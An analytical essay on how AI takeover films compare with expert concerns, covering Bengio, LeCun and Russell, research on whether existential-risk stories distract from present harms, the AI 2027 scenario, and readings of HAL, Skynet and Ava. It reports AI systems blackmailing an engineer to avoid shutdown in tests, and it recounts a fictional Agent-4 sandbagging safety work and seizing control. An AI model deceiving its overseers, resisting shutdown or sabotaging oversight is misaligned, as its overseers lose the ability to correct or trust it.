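The Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of the methods behind modern AI, disliked the *Terminator* films long before he became known for his own warnings about AI. When *Terminator: Dark Fate* came out in 2019, he told BBC News in *Why Terminator* that the films did not match how people build AI systems, then or in the foreseeable future. He said that superintelligent systems were very far off, that there might be fundamental obstacles to getting much beyond human intelligence, and that the best systems of the time could not even control the body of a mouse. He thought people should worry more about how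 humans would abuse AI, for example in surveillance and war.

Bengio, a "godfather of AI" who founded the AI safety non-profit LawZero, told Stone (2025) in *Science fiction warned AI could end humanity* that AI could threaten humanity's existence without being self-aware. A terrorist could use a system trained in virology to create a pandemic, or in theory a system might come up with a biological weapon itself, especially if people stood in its way. He said that AI systems in many experiments had behaved badly to avoid being shut down. Stone notes that these experiments don't prove that AI will ever try to wipe people out. Bengio answered that people can't ignore the possibility just because it seems improbable.

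In 2019 he stressed that the dangerous capabilities were distant and that people might abuse AI. By 2025 he thought the danger was nearer, and he also worried about what AI systems might do on their own. The remark about the mouse had become much less convincing too, since a system that designs a virus doesn't need to control a body.

But he was still worried about misuse, and he still didn't expect events to unfold as they do in a film. He told Stone that AI would improve unevenly, with systems strong at some tasks and weak at others, and that there might never be a moment when machines cross into human-like intelligence. So he could still object to how the films portray AI, even after he had taken back much of his reassurance about the danger.

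Bengio gave Stone rising test scores and experimental results as his reasons, and did not cite any film. A *Terminator* fan who feared superintelligence in 2019 was in one respect closer to Bengio's later view than Bengio was at the time. But the fan would have been just as afraid if the experiments had gone the other way.

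## The case that films frighten people about the wrong thing

Yudkowsky and Bostrom dislike the usual AI plot partly because the real disaster could be worse. Other critics think people should be less afraid of a machine takeover, or should worry about something else first. Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton for work on modern AI, describes a machine takeover as science fiction. Joanna Bryson, who studies AI ethics, wants people to look at the harm AI already does. Others worry that officials who fear what the films show will write bad laws. These arguments are independent, and the evidence for them differs.

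### Whether takeover is only science fiction

LeCun said in Seoul on 12 October 2026 that AI taking over the world was only science fiction, according to the Korean news report *Yann LeCun: "AI ruling humanity is science fiction"* (Park, 2026). He said that current systems, except in mathematics and software, mostly reproduce knowledge people already have, and that developers can adjust language models not to give dangerous answers. He also expects AI to improve gradually in many fields, which would rule out an all-powerful machine arriving suddenly.

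He thinks language models are poor at dealing with the physical world. On the same visit, he said that no robot can do what a ten-year-old can, and that no car can fully drive itself, although a teenager learns to drive in a few hours (The Korea Times' *AI pioneer sees Korea's role in developing world model* (2026)). In September he had told an audience in Paris that language models were not a viable path to human-like intelligence (Alliancy's *les LLM ne mèneront pas vers une intelligence humaine* (2026)).

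These are technical reasons, and calling an AI takeover science fiction adds nothing to them. BBC News compares the *Terminator* films to *Jaws*, which gave many people a false idea of sharks. Someone who fears sharks because of *Jaws* is right that sharks sometimes bite people but probably wrong about how often, and would need records of shark attacks to find out. Similarly, a fear of AI that comes from a film may still be justified.

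The investor Nathan Benaich told the BBC that science fiction often reveals more about its creators and their culture than about technology. Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* (2026) makes a similar point about stories in which AI develops a will to survive. This may explain why people enjoy such stories, but a story that expresses its author's worries can also describe something that could happen.

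LeCun has also argued that AI would not want to take over. In Scientific American's *Don't Fear the Terminator* (2019), he and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador wrote that people have a survival instinct and an urge to dominate because they evolved. They argued that AI systems, which did not evolve, have no such instinct, and that their intelligence "can serve whatever goals we set for it". This is a good objection to films in which a machine becomes intelligent and immediately wants power. *The selfish machine*, an Effective Altruism Forum essay that goes on to question LeCun's argument, accepts that two equally intelligent beings can have completely different aims, or none. Many AI safety researchers would agree, but would add that intelligence doesn't guarantee good aims either.

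*Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* reproduces a public exchange with LeCun and Zador in which the computer scientist Stuart Russell and Bengio challenged the argument. The dispute was about instrumental convergence, which people can understand without having seen a film. It holds that a machine has a reason to avoid shutdown even if it has no survival instinct.

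LeCun responds to such worries by saying that engineers can make AI safe. In Seoul he said that, with proper safety standards, developing AI would be safer than building jet aircraft. But aircraft don't behave better when inspected, and Christiano fears that tests might select AI systems that only seem friendly. Much of the disagreement is about whether engineers could detect this in time.

Russell has since offered another reply. Developers train language models to imitate human writing, and people want to stay alive and gain power, so he expects the models to acquire those aims too. If he is right, a machine could pick up something like a survival instinct without having evolved. He told a conference in India that systems facing shutdown in tests had read the email of the engineer responsible, found evidence of wrongdoing and blackmailed him (Hindustan Times' *AI that learns from humans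 is picking up our survival instinct*). The tests show that some systems can behave this way in a situation researchers have set up, but not how often they would do so elsewhere or that they have the instinct Russell claims they have.

Russell's reasons don't come from films, but a sceptic who hears only his examples could understandably think they do. In NDTV's *Can AI Destroy Humanity?*, he asks how people could keep power forever over entities more powerful than themselves. He then suggests that machines might "turn off the sun for a few days" and freeze the Earth.

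LeCun may be right that today's systems are too limited to take over. But skill with software, one of his two exceptions, is what an AI system would need to break into computers or help build a better AI. In *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, he told Forlini (2026) that the agents in recent incidents, including the break-in at Hugging Face, were "doing exactly what they've been asked to do" in badly designed test environments. Better test environments might well have prevented the break-in, but a system that follows its instructions in a way its developers never intended is still misaligned.

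His own company, AMI Labs, is trying to overcome the limits he describes by developing "world models", which would let AI systems predict the consequences of their actions. If it succeeds, those limits will no longer be a reason to feel safe.

### Whether takeover stories distract from present harms

In 2019 Bryson told BBC News that AI was already helping people to destroy democracies and corrupt economies. The article also cited facial recognition used to track Uighurs in China, automated accounts used to manipulate elections, and faked videos. Stephanie Hare, who writes about technology ethics, worried about police using AI to predict crime and about systems that nobody can explain refusing people mortgages or parole. Curtin argues in *Apocalypse Delayed*, a 2026 textbook chapter on *Terminator 2*, that films increase public fear in a way that draws attention away from dangers like these.

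Present harms are at a disadvantage because they often make dull stories. The Royal Society report points out that biased decisions and unreliable digital infrastructure are harder to turn into a compelling narrative than a humanoid robot. It also warns that people who picture robots replacing workers one by one may overlook how new kinds of business change jobs. An academic interviewed for *Expert views about missing AI narratives* said that vivid stories make superintelligence easy to talk about, but that this doesn't make it the greatest risk.

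A film whose villain is a machine can also make viewers forget the people who built the machine. Bryson complains that the press treats AI like something dug out of the ground or found on Mars, and would rather see photographs of the cubicles where developers work. An essay in The Wire, an Indian publication, asks why the people who profit from AI are leading the calls to focus on existential risk. It suggests that they would lose less by talking about a hypothetical threat than by fixing the harm they are already doing. LeCun thinks the warnings are bad for the industry, and told Forlini they were "the worst marketing campaign you can possibly imagine".

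The claim that these warnings distract people combines several claims about cause and effect. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) considers a version in which talk of existential risk increases hype and investment, which then draw attention away from present harms. The paper offers a simpler explanation for the timing: ChatGPT's success attracted the investment, and the rapid development that followed made people worry about existential risk. Even if the talk did increase investment, that wouldn't show that the investment made people neglect present harms.

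Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, ran three online experiments with 10,800 people in total to test whether warnings about existential risk make people care less about present harms (*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, 2025). Some participants read five headlines, each with a short introductory text, about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read about immediate harms or about benefits, and a control group read nothing. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that differences in style would not affect the answers. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various harms, how likely the harms were within ten years, and how serious they would be.

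The headlines about existential risk raised people's ratings of AI's ability to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and by 0.25 in the third. If they also distracted people from immediate harms, ratings of those harms should have fallen. The table shows how those ratings differed from the control group's.

| Rating of immediate harms | February 2024: 3,000 people, US | May 2024: 3,000 people, UK and US | June 2024: 4,800 people, US |
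|---|---|---|---|
| AI's ability to cause them (1 to 5) | +0.18 | – | +0.12 |
| Likelihood within ten years (1 to 10) | – | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact if they happened (1 to 10) | – | −0.42 | +0.11 |

Only one of these ratings fell, in May, when people who had read about existential risk expected immediate harms to have a smaller impact. The researchers had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and testing that many will probably produce some differences by chance. After they corrected for this, the fall narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance, and the larger June experiment did not repeat it. Of the differences in the table, only February's increase clearly passed the corrected test. Participants in June also rated immediate harms as more likely than existential ones, whichever headlines they had read.

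Hoes does not seem to have hoped that her results would vindicate people who fear a takeover. She called the existential threat "sci-fi doom" in her announcement of the results, which is quoted in *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*.

The experiments tested news-style messages, not films. Most people in the control group had presumably already come across the *Terminator* story, so comparing the groups shows the effect of reading five more warnings, not the effect of decades of such films. A two-hour film might also affect people differently from a headline, and the effect of either might change over time.

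The results also don't show how institutions behave. A voter can worry about both biased software and extinction, but a parliamentary committee that spends a morning on one has less time for the other. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research, concludes that the experiments are evidence against distraction in individuals but don't show what happens to funding or regulators' attention. It cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential plans for governing AI can make documented harms less visible. To blame films for this, critics would have to show that films helped shape those plans.

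Stories about takeover may be a poor way to hold public attention. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that messages about extinction have not produced lasting public action, partly because people avoid thinking about death. They found that concern about AI rises when messages are about nearer harms, such as lost jobs, damaged relationships and poor mental health. So even people who want action on existential risk may have reason to talk about present harms.

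Some AI films are useful for talking about present harms. Hare thought the 2023 extinction warning was irresponsible, but she told the BBC that she uses *The Matrix* to start conversations with clients about faked videos and election misinformation. She also explained the danger of relying on technology people don't understand by using *Minority Report*, in which a supposedly unquestionable system predicts that a policeman will commit murder. Bryson herself thought it was good for *Terminator: Dark Fate* to make people think about autonomous weapons.

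### Whether fear learned from films produces bad law

The legal version of the complaint concerns three proposals for dealing with existential risk: an industry pause, a legal moratorium, and a federal agency to license advanced AI. Some social science research suggests that stories about murderous machines encourage a negative view of AI, so critics want lawmakers to account for the influence of fiction before they decide. The critics also warn that a pause might be hard to end, because people tend to prefer existing arrangements, and that licensing could stifle innovation.

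This is a good reason to examine the proposals carefully, but the preference for existing arrangements also makes a pause hard to introduce. Whether licensing is worth its drawbacks depends on how dangerous AI is, which a history of cinema can't establish. People can also debate the drawbacks directly, as Goldman (2024) does in *Generative AI Is Doomed* when he contrasts the push for strong regulation of AI with the light regulation that helped the internet grow in the 1990s.

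The Royal Society report says a misleading story could affect policy either because officials believe it or because they respond to a public that does. The report applies this to hopes as well as fears, so a film about a friendly robot could in principle lead to bad policy too. Governments that expect too much from a technology may not intervene, and it may then grow in ways that conflict with society's values or create a bubble that does harm when it bursts.

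The report compares AI with genetically modified crops, which are often cited as a useful technology held back by fear. Supporters promised rice enriched with vitamin A and crops that could survive drought. Opponents worried about safety and genes spreading between plants, and asked who would control the crops and who would profit. The report says the crops became a "lightning rod" for wider concerns about globalisation, corporate power and the legacy of colonialism. Such concerns can draw debate away from a technology's actual risks and benefits.

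The comparison shows that public arguments about a technology can be about more than its safety, but it provides little evidence about films. The report's account comes from participants in the debates and concentrates on non-fictional stories. Much of the opposition was also about corporate power, a subject that critics of AI films want people to discuss more. Fear of nuclear power, another of the report's comparisons, is even less like a false fear learned from fiction, because people had seen Hiroshima, Nagasaki and Chernobyl.

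To trace a law to a film, a historian would need evidence that lawmakers took the fear from the film and would otherwise have written a different law. The report's discussion of bad regulation gives no example that meets this test. The legal complaint shows that films make people more negative about AI, but that doesn't meet the test either. Brin's story about Reagan and *WarGames* does connect a film to a decision, but the decision was to investigate computer security, which was a sensible concern.

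California's 2024 bill on AI safeguards doesn't clearly show that films lead to AI laws, even though much of the debate was about rogue AI and catastrophe. Mark Lemley, a law professor at Stanford, doubted that the bill's benefits outweighed its drawbacks, but he thought its sponsors saw it as an effort to reduce the risk of AI (Stanford Law School's *Is a "Rogue AI" Catastrophe Coming?*). Researchers had been giving technical arguments for such risks for years, so the sponsors didn't need a film to become worried. The governor also vetoed the bill, so even if films had inspired it, they would not have produced a law.

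LeCun is more worried that large technology companies will influence AI laws to protect themselves from new competitors, according to El Destape's *Está delirando*. Public fear might make that easier, but a company with good lobbyists could do it even if films had never made people afraid of AI.

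## The case for writing different stories

Many critics of rogue AI films still want stories about AI. They accept that a film can reach someone who will never read a technical paper, but think the famous films waste the opportunity. Yglesias's wish for a film of *The Caves of Steel* was a mild version of this view. The Future of Life Institute complained that early articles about its work all carried a picture of the Terminator, and has since run a world-building contest and supported storytellers.

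Some of these people want warnings that describe the danger more accurately. Others want stories about good futures that an audience could believe in. One small group of forecasters has tried to write both.

### A forecast written as a story

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, April 2025) is a month-by-month account of how AI might escape human control. Daniel Kokotajlo runs the AI Futures Project, a non-profit research group. He previously worked on governance at OpenAI, where he wrote internal reports on how the race to human-level AI might unfold, and left because he thought the company was acting recklessly, according to The Star's *This AI forecast predicts storms ahead* (2025). His co-authors included Eli Lifland, a forecaster with a strong record, and the blogger Scott Alexander, who rewrote the material to make it engaging.

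The AI Futures Project describes an unusual way of plotting a story. It wrote what it expected to happen up to mid-2025, then did the same for the next period, and so on until the story ended. Then it threw the draft away and started again. For 2025 and 2026 it mostly extended existing trends in computing power, algorithms and test scores. It also ran about 25 tabletop exercises, in which people act out a crisis by playing the governments and companies involved, and collected comments from more than 100 people. In a rougher scenario written in 2021, Kokotajlo had got many things wrong but correctly predicted American export controls on AI chips and training runs costing $100 million.

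The story follows OpenBrain, a fictional American company that uses its AI systems to speed up AI research. China steals one of the systems, and fear of losing a few months' lead affects almost every later decision. By September 2027 OpenBrain is running 300,000 copies of Agent-4, which is better at AI research than any human and thinks roughly 50 times as fast.

Agent-4 is misaligned for an undramatic reason. Its training rewarded success at difficult tasks, but outside a narrow range of checkable subjects it couldn't distinguish honest claims from ones that only looked honest. Agent-4 ends up wanting to succeed and treating the company's rules as a nuisance. It doesn't try to escape, because the company will let it design its own successor if it seems trustworthy.

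Then OpenBrain finds that adding random noise to copies of Agent-4 makes them better at some safety research, which suggests that Agent-4 had been doing that work badly on purpose. Somebody leaks a memo to the *New York Times*, Congress issues subpoenas, and a fifth of Americans name AI as the country's most important problem. A committee of company and government representatives has to decide whether to stop using Agent-4. The evidence against it is only circumstantial, and a Chinese rival is two months behind.

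The story has two endings. In the "race" ending, the committee votes 6–4 to carry on. Agent-4 designs Agent-5 to serve Agent-4's interests, and Agent-5 wins officials' trust through ordinary lobbying and office politics. Agent-5 and a Chinese system encourage their governments to build up arms, then propose a peace deal under which a single new system replaces both AIs. The new system secretly keeps their goals. By 2030 people are in the way of its factories and solar panels, so it kills most of them within hours with biological weapons, and drones kill the survivors.

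In the "slowdown" ending, humans remain in control. The team wrote this ending second, to show a more hopeful outcome from the same starting point. The AI Futures Project says it is not recommending this ending and disagrees with many of the choices in both endings, although it thinks slowing down is better than racing.

The plot avoids most of the faults that critics find in *The Terminator*. Agent-4 cares about people roughly as much as most people care about insects, but it doesn't hate them. Robots and drones attack people only after the machines have already won, and nobody gets a second chance. People probably lose control for good at the end of 2027, which a studio might struggle to sell as a climax because it happens during an economic boom, when politics has become friendlier and every phone has wonderful new apps.

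*AI 2027* is also a story about a warning that fails. The safety researchers' memo is accurate, it reaches the whole country, many people believe it, and the government responds by tightening its control of the company. But the response consists of quick fixes that hide the signs of trouble without removing the trouble. Later, the public remembers earlier AI scares that came to nothing and ignores the few people who are still worried.

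### The readers in government

Vice President JD Vance read the scenario, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). Antena 3's *Sfârșitul vine mai târziu, AI-ul nu va mai distruge lumea în curând*, a Romanian summary of a *Guardian* report, says only that he appeared to refer to it in a May 2025 interview while discussing the arms race with China. Rodriguez and Cox (2026), introducing a podcast interview with Kokotajlo, put the scenario's total readership in the millions.

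Fiction written to make a point usually reaches fewer people than a studio film. But a story that a vice president reads may not need a large audience, and very few writers on AI safety have had a reader like that. Controlling what such a reader concludes is harder. The committee in *AI 2027* keeps using Agent-4 because it is afraid of China, and an official who already shares that fear may finish the story thinking the committee's decision was reasonable.

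A more accurate story doesn't make people forget the older ones. When Kokotajlo discussed his forecast on the *New York Times* podcast Interesting Times, the host, Ross Douthat, asked in his introduction when Skynet would be fully operational.

### How the predictions have done

The AI Futures Project put dates and numbers in its story so that people could later find out who was right, whereas viewers can't usefully check *The Terminator* against events. In February 2026 the team compared its predictions for 2025 with what had happened. For each number, it estimated the pace of real events as a percentage of the pace in the story, so 100 per cent would mean that events were exactly on schedule.

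The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) reports an overall result of about 65 per cent. The team judged most of the predictions without numbers to be on schedule.

| Subject | In the story | In reality |
|---|---|---|
| Leading company's annual revenue | $18 billion | About $20 billion (OpenAI) |
| First $500 billion valuation | June 2025 | October 2025 (OpenAI) |
| Leading company's lead over its rivals | 3 to 9 months | 0 to 2 months |
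| AI assistants that carry out tasks | Impressive but unreliable, and not widely used | Much the same |
| How much AI speeds up AI research | – | Behind schedule |

If progress continued at 65 per cent of the predicted pace, the transition from fully automated coding to superintelligence, which takes up most of 2027 in the story, would happen between late 2027 and mid-2029. Because the team expected growth in computing power and research staff to slow, it moved the range to between mid-2028 and mid-2030. Lifland's own forecast was later still, with an even chance of fully automated coding by the early 2030s. The AI Futures Project's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved the team's dates slightly closer again.

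The team graded its own predictions, and some were easy to get right. It admits that one long passage about how companies train AI was already true when it published the story. One result also depends on which version of the forecast is used. The length of coding task that AI systems could complete was growing at 104 per cent of the pace in the team's model, but at only 66 per cent of the pace in the graph it originally published, which contained an error.

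A bigger limitation is that nothing very frightening happens in the story's first year. Correctly predicting a company's revenue is weak evidence that a system like Agent-4 would deceive its makers. The team says its forecasts up to 2026 are much better grounded than the later ones, because after that AI systems begin to speed up AI research and past trends stop being a good guide. So far, the grades mostly show that the team is good at forecasting the AI industry, which is a reason to take its views on takeover seriously but doesn't test them.

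### The trouble with a date in the title

Yudkowsky's objection to treating stories as evidence applies to *AI 2027* as much as to *The Matrix*. The many details that make the plot of *AI 2027* convincing also make it less likely.

In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland accepts that vague claims are more likely to be true, but he still finds it valuable to work out a specific case in detail, even an unlikely one. The AI 2027 team compares the exercise to predicting how a third world war would go, which it calls an impossible task, and points out that the American military still rehearses a war over Taiwan. To write a detailed scenario, the team had to ask how a very intelligent system could earn officials' trust and what the Chinese government would do in the meantime. It could have skipped those questions if it had only claimed that the system would find some way to win.

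This is a good defence of writing scenarios, but the people who write them get most of the benefit. Readers who argue with each step may get some of it too, and the team offered prizes for the best alternative scenarios. Someone who remembers only that an AI kills everyone in 2030 has learned much less.

In *The AI 2027 doomsday scenario has officially been postponed*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus again calls the scenario "a work of fiction, not a work of science" and says that events will almost certainly not follow it exactly. The AI 2027 team would agree with the second point, since it said from the start that the scenario was one of many possible futures. Marcus's complaint about the scenario's readers is harder to answer. He believes the White House absorbed the story's talking points and that national policy now rests on a fantasy, though he doesn't identify a decision that officials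 would have made differently without it. He reports that when the team moved its dates back, the White House adviser Sriram Krishnan was angry at having been misled.

Part of the confusion was about what the date meant. In the team's forecasts, 2027 was the most likely single year for human-level AI to arrive, which is different from the year by which they thought it would probably have arrived. Suppose a forecaster gives 2027 a 20 per cent chance, 2028 15 per cent, and 2029 and 2030 10 per cent each, with the rest spread over later years. The most likely year is 2027, but the total doesn't pass 50 per cent until 2030. The team added a note explaining this to the top of the scenario in November 2025, after people had been discussing it for seven months. Anyone who knew only the title had no reason to suspect that the forecast was so uncertain.

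Yudkowsky has since used a story. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, his 2025 book with the AI safety researcher Nate Soares, includes a fictional AI takeover, and they tell readers not to treat its details as a forecast. This is consistent with his earlier objection if the book's argument still works without the story. But the experience with *AI 2027* suggests that some readers will treat such details as a forecast anyway.

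Another solution is to publish several stories together. *The future of AI*, from the Centre for Future Generations, offers policymakers five scenarios, ranging from a new "AI winter", when progress stalls, to an intelligence explosion. Officials can test a proposed law against all five to see whether it would help in more than one. Having several scenarios also makes it much harder to mistake a single plot for the future. But the stories lose some of their power, because few people will worry much about five incompatible futures.

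### A good future with the steps included

In July 2026 Kokotajlo's team, the AI Futures Project, published a hopeful story called *AI 2040*, subtitled "Plan A". It describes what the team thinks should happen, which the team doesn't predict but considers plausible enough to aim for. In the story, superintelligence would arrive in 2030 without intervention, but the American and Chinese governments agree to delay it until 2040 and check each other's compliance. AI research becomes public, and dozens of companies around the world catch up with the leaders. The governments also deliberately enter a stand-off that the team calls ["mutually assured compute destruction"]([S9]).

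One reason to write different stories is that many people can't picture AI going well. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), Alexander asks whether it is a problem if a person's brain produces only an error message when they try. Research on the "imagination gap", people's habit of describing bad AI futures in detail and good ones vaguely, suggests he is right that this is difficult. The team also suspects that science fiction tropes influence how AI systems behave, which would be a separate reason to care about what people write.

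A good future also has to be believable, and some readers didn't believe this one. A commenter on the team's announcement admired the detail but thought the story relied on politicians adopting the AI safety community's worldview by 2028, and asked why the American government never takes over the AI companies. In the *AI 2040 Plan A thread* on the Effective Altruism Forum, another reader wondered who such scenarios were for, since much of the story would be too strange to persuade a politician. Kokotajlo told Axios that it was still good to recommend the right thing to an audience that probably wouldn't listen. That is a reasonable defence of a policy proposal, but a story meant to change minds has to reach people who will listen.

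Hopeful fiction can also serve as advertising. An AI company would like people to associate its products with cured diseases and the end of poverty. The "race" ending of *AI 2027* shows that world in 2029, a year before the machines kill everyone, and the story would work well as an advertisement if it stopped there. *AI 2040* would work poorly because its happy ending depends on governments slowing the companies down and on the companies publishing nearly everything except the trained systems themselves. A reader who suspects that a hopeful story is an advertisement can check who brings about the happy ending and whether anyone had to restrain the companies first.

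Marcus makes the same accusation against frightening stories. He says that *AI 2027* is practically marketing material for OpenAI and Anthropic, because investors will give those companies more money if they believe human-level AI is imminent. Kokotajlo and colleagues say they have no desire to hype AI, but a story can help a company even if its writers don't intend it to. LeCun is as skeptical of the warnings as Marcus, but he thinks they are terrible marketing. Both could be partly right, since a story that excites investors may also make voters want to regulate the company. Neither man offers figures to show which effect is larger.

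## How closely film plots match the technical concerns

People who argue about AI films often misremember them. Dylan Matthews got the plot of *The Terminator* wrong in an article rejecting the comparison between the film and AI risk. When skluug pointed this out, Matthews admitted that he hadn't seen the film for a while. Whether a film matches the concerns of AI safety researchers depends mainly on why its machine becomes dangerous, and the reasons are quite different across the well-known films.

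### Machines that do what people told them

In *2001*, HAL 9000 kills to protect a mission. When an astronaut outside the ship asks to be let in, HAL answers, "This mission is too important for me to allow you to jeopardize it." NPR's *Cineplexity* played the line in a September 2026 discussion of killer AI in films. HAL's reasoning is very close to instrumental convergence, because HAL knows that the crew mean to disconnect it and expects the mission to suffer if they do.

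The film is less clear about what went wrong with HAL. The BBC suggests that HAL could be following its orders, though not in the way people expected. But HAL also reports a fault that the astronauts can't find, so a viewer could blame the killings on a broken computer. In a sequel, *2010*, HAL fails because it was ordered both to be honest with the crew and to hide the mission's purpose from them. AI safety researchers worry about a less obvious failure, in which nothing breaks, nobody gives a foolish order, and training still produces a system with the wrong priorities. HAL is also easy to stop once someone reaches it, because it is a single machine that the surviving astronaut can disconnect by hand.

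In *Colossus: The Forbin Project*, the American government builds a computer called Colossus to prevent war and gives it control of the country's missiles. Colossus finds its Soviet equivalent, joins with it, and threatens to fire missiles unless people obey. Nobody manages to switch it off. It does end war, as its makers wanted, but they also wanted people to stay in charge. It then orders the construction of a more powerful machine that it has designed, which is how I. J. Good's intelligence explosion would begin. The plot is least convincing when Colossus announces its demands while people still maintain it and could attack it. A system in that position would usually do better to seem obedient until it no longer needed them.

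In *WarGames*, the film that disturbed Ronald Reagan, a military computer treats nuclear war as a game it has to win. A teenager starts the game without knowing what he has connected to, and the computer continues it with real missiles after he stops. It is trying to win, not to harm anyone, and its goal doesn't distinguish a simulated city from a real one. The computer does well by a measure that leaves out what its makers care about most, even though they chose it.

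The ending of *WarGames* is misleading. The computer tries out every strategy, finds that nobody can win a nuclear war, and gives up. Practice makes a system better at pursuing the goal it already has, and that saves everyone here only because no strategy wins. If there had been a winning strategy, the extra practice would have made the computer more dangerous.

In *I, Robot* (2004), VIKI, a central computer bound by Asimov's laws, reasons that people harm themselves through war and pollution, so it has robots confine them to their homes and take charge. The plot is a milder version of the padded cells that a commenter on Yudkowsky's essay derived from the same rule. It shows how a rule that sounds safe can have consequences its writers never considered. But developers don't give modern AI systems their goals by writing laws, so better wording wouldn't help if the wrong goal came from training.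 Real engineers also can't count on the film's ending, in which a robot with human feelings helps a detective destroy VIKI and the other robots become harmless at once.

### What Skynet wants

The first two *Terminator* films explain Skynet's motive in a few lines, which skluug quotes. In the first, a soldier from the future says Skynet "saw all people as a threat, not just the ones on the other side". In *Terminator 2*, Skynet becomes self-aware, its panicked operators "try to pull the plug", and it fights back. Neither explanation mentions hatred. *Uncertainties and ambivalence surrounding AI* (Baker, 2024) also describes Skynet as a system that perceives humans as a threat.

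The two explanations differ slightly. In *Terminator 2*, Skynet defends itself after people try to shut it down, much as HAL does in *2001*. The soldier's speech in the first film describes a defence system that starts to count everybody as an enemy, and mentions no attempt to switch it off. That sounds more like a machine applying its purpose too broadly.

Instrumental convergence requires a goal beyond survival, and neither film gives Skynet one. HAL has its mission, but Skynet seems to want only to survive, and *Terminator 2* links this desire to the moment it becomes self-aware. A viewer could reasonably conclude that a machine is safe until it becomes conscious. In the technical argument, the danger comes from a system having a goal and the ability to plan, and consciousness makes no difference.

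The films are better on how Skynet gets its power. The soldier calls it "hooked into everything, trusted to run it all", and in the sequel officials remove human decisions from strategic defence before anything goes wrong. Scott Detrow, an NPR presenter, took the lesson to be that an AI with too much power will seize control and come to kill people. Avoiding giving a system too much power is sound advice whenever people don't fully understand it, whether or not it would ever attack them.

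Agent Smith, a program that polices the simulated world in *The Matrix*, clearly hates humanity. He says that "human beings are a disease", and skluug suspects that people who think Skynet hates humanity may be confusing *The Terminator* with *The Matrix*. The most useful idea in *The Matrix* is that people could lose control and never notice. But the film's machines keep people alive because they need human bodies for electricity, while a real system might have no reason to.

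### Quieter ways to lose control

In *Ex Machina*, the head of a search engine company brings in a programmer called Caleb to judge whether a robot, Ava, is conscious. Ava wins Caleb's trust, deceives him into helping her escape, and leaves him locked in the building to die. Geoff Brumfiel, who covers science for NPR, found this the most frightening of the AI films because viewers realise at the end that they never knew what Ava was thinking. People who test real AI systems for friendly behaviour have the same problem.

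Nathan's experiment has another flaw. He says late in the film that he was really testing whether Ava could manipulate Caleb into helping her escape. Her escape attempt is therefore what he was testing for, and he runs the test in a building that can't hold her if she succeeds. The film is less realistic about the source of her wish for freedom, which seems to come with her intelligence. Endres and Frieß note in *Fiction meets fact* that science fiction often gives robots and AI human-like emotions and intentions, whereas the problems engineers actually face are different.

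The Center for AI Safety uses *WALL-E* as an example of dependence on machines, which the film shows without an escape or a war. The passengers on its spaceship can barely stand, and robots do everything for them. The ship's autopilot is also misaligned, because it obeys a secret, centuries-old order never to return to Earth and fights the captain even though the reason for the order has gone. The film is too hopeful about recovery. The captain switches the autopilot off and takes everyone home, but people who had forgotten how to do anything for themselves would be in trouble as soon as the machines stopped.

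In *Her*, the operating system Samantha turns out to be talking to thousands of other people at the same time. She develops far beyond human intelligence and leaves with the other operating systems. The film shows well how attached people can become to a product they don't understand.

In *Untold AI* (2018), Chris Noessel, who runs a website about technology in science fiction, describes the AI abandoning people as one of the best possible outcomes if it escapes control. He thinks a superintelligence would be more likely to treat people as resources for its own goals.

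### Scoring films against the experts' advice

*Untold AI* attempts this kind of comparison systematically. After a workshop in Norway in 2017, Noessel listed about 120 films and television shows, the earliest being *Metropolis* (1927). For each, he asked what a viewer could reasonably conclude about real AI, which gave him 35 "takeaways". He then collected manifestos from groups concerned with the future of AI, merged their recommendations into one list, and looked for matches with the takeaways. For example, he matched the takeaway that AI will try to subjugate people with the recommendation that AI should share human goals.

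In *Untold AI video* and the posts collected with it, Noessel also ranks the shows. Each gained a point for every takeaway that matched a recommendation and lost five for every "pointless and distracting myth", with the Future of Life Institute supplying a list of myths. He multiplied the total by the show's critics' rating on the website Rotten Tomatoes:

score = (matches − 5 × myths) × critics' rating

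A show with four matches, no myths and a rating of 90 per cent would score 3.6. One myth would reduce that to −0.9.

*Person of Interest*, a 2011–2016 television series about two rival surveillance AIs, ranked first by a wide margin. *Alien* came second because a company in the film uses a ship's computer and an android to put a dangerous creature ahead of the crew. *Colossus* was third, *2001* fourth, *Ex Machina* sixth and *The Terminator* eighth.

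The ranking reflects reviews as well as accuracy, so an accurate film with bad reviews scores lower than an equally accurate film with good ones. The effect reverses below zero. If two films both have a total of −3 before the ratings are applied, the one critics liked more ends up with the lower score. That might be fair if good films mislead more people, but Noessel doesn't give this as his reason.

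How often each takeaway appears is more informative. The table gives the frequency rank of ten of the 35 takeaways, along with the average rating of the shows that contained each one.

| What the story suggests | Place by frequency | Average critics' rating |
|---|---|---|
| Evil people will use AI for evil | 2 | 60% |
| AI will try to subjugate people | 3 | 68% |
| AI will deceive people | 4 | 72% |
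| AI will be evil | 7 | 64% |
| AI will suddenly develop sentience or emotions | 10 | 42% |
| People will not matter to AI | 15 | 76% |
| AI will violently defend itself | 16 | 82% |
| People will rely on AI too much and lose skills | 19 | 95% |
| AI will resist changes to a harmful goal | 25 | 53% |
| AI will interpret instructions in surprising ways | 26 | 52% |

The two takeaways closest to misalignment are at the bottom. Viewers have seen far more machines that want to rule them than machines that misunderstand an instruction, although engineers already deal with misunderstood instructions. Stories about dependence are also fairly rare, but the few have excellent reviews, so a studio could presumably make more without boring people. However, the average ratings for the rarer takeaways come from only a few shows, and critics were rating whole films rather than their takeaways.

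Noessel found 22 recommendations in at least one show and 27 in none. A later version of the analysis puts the number missing at 29. No show covered the recommendations that AI should:

- explain its reasoning, especially in court cases and after failures
- say how confident it is in a decision
- let people object to a decision and ask a human to review it.

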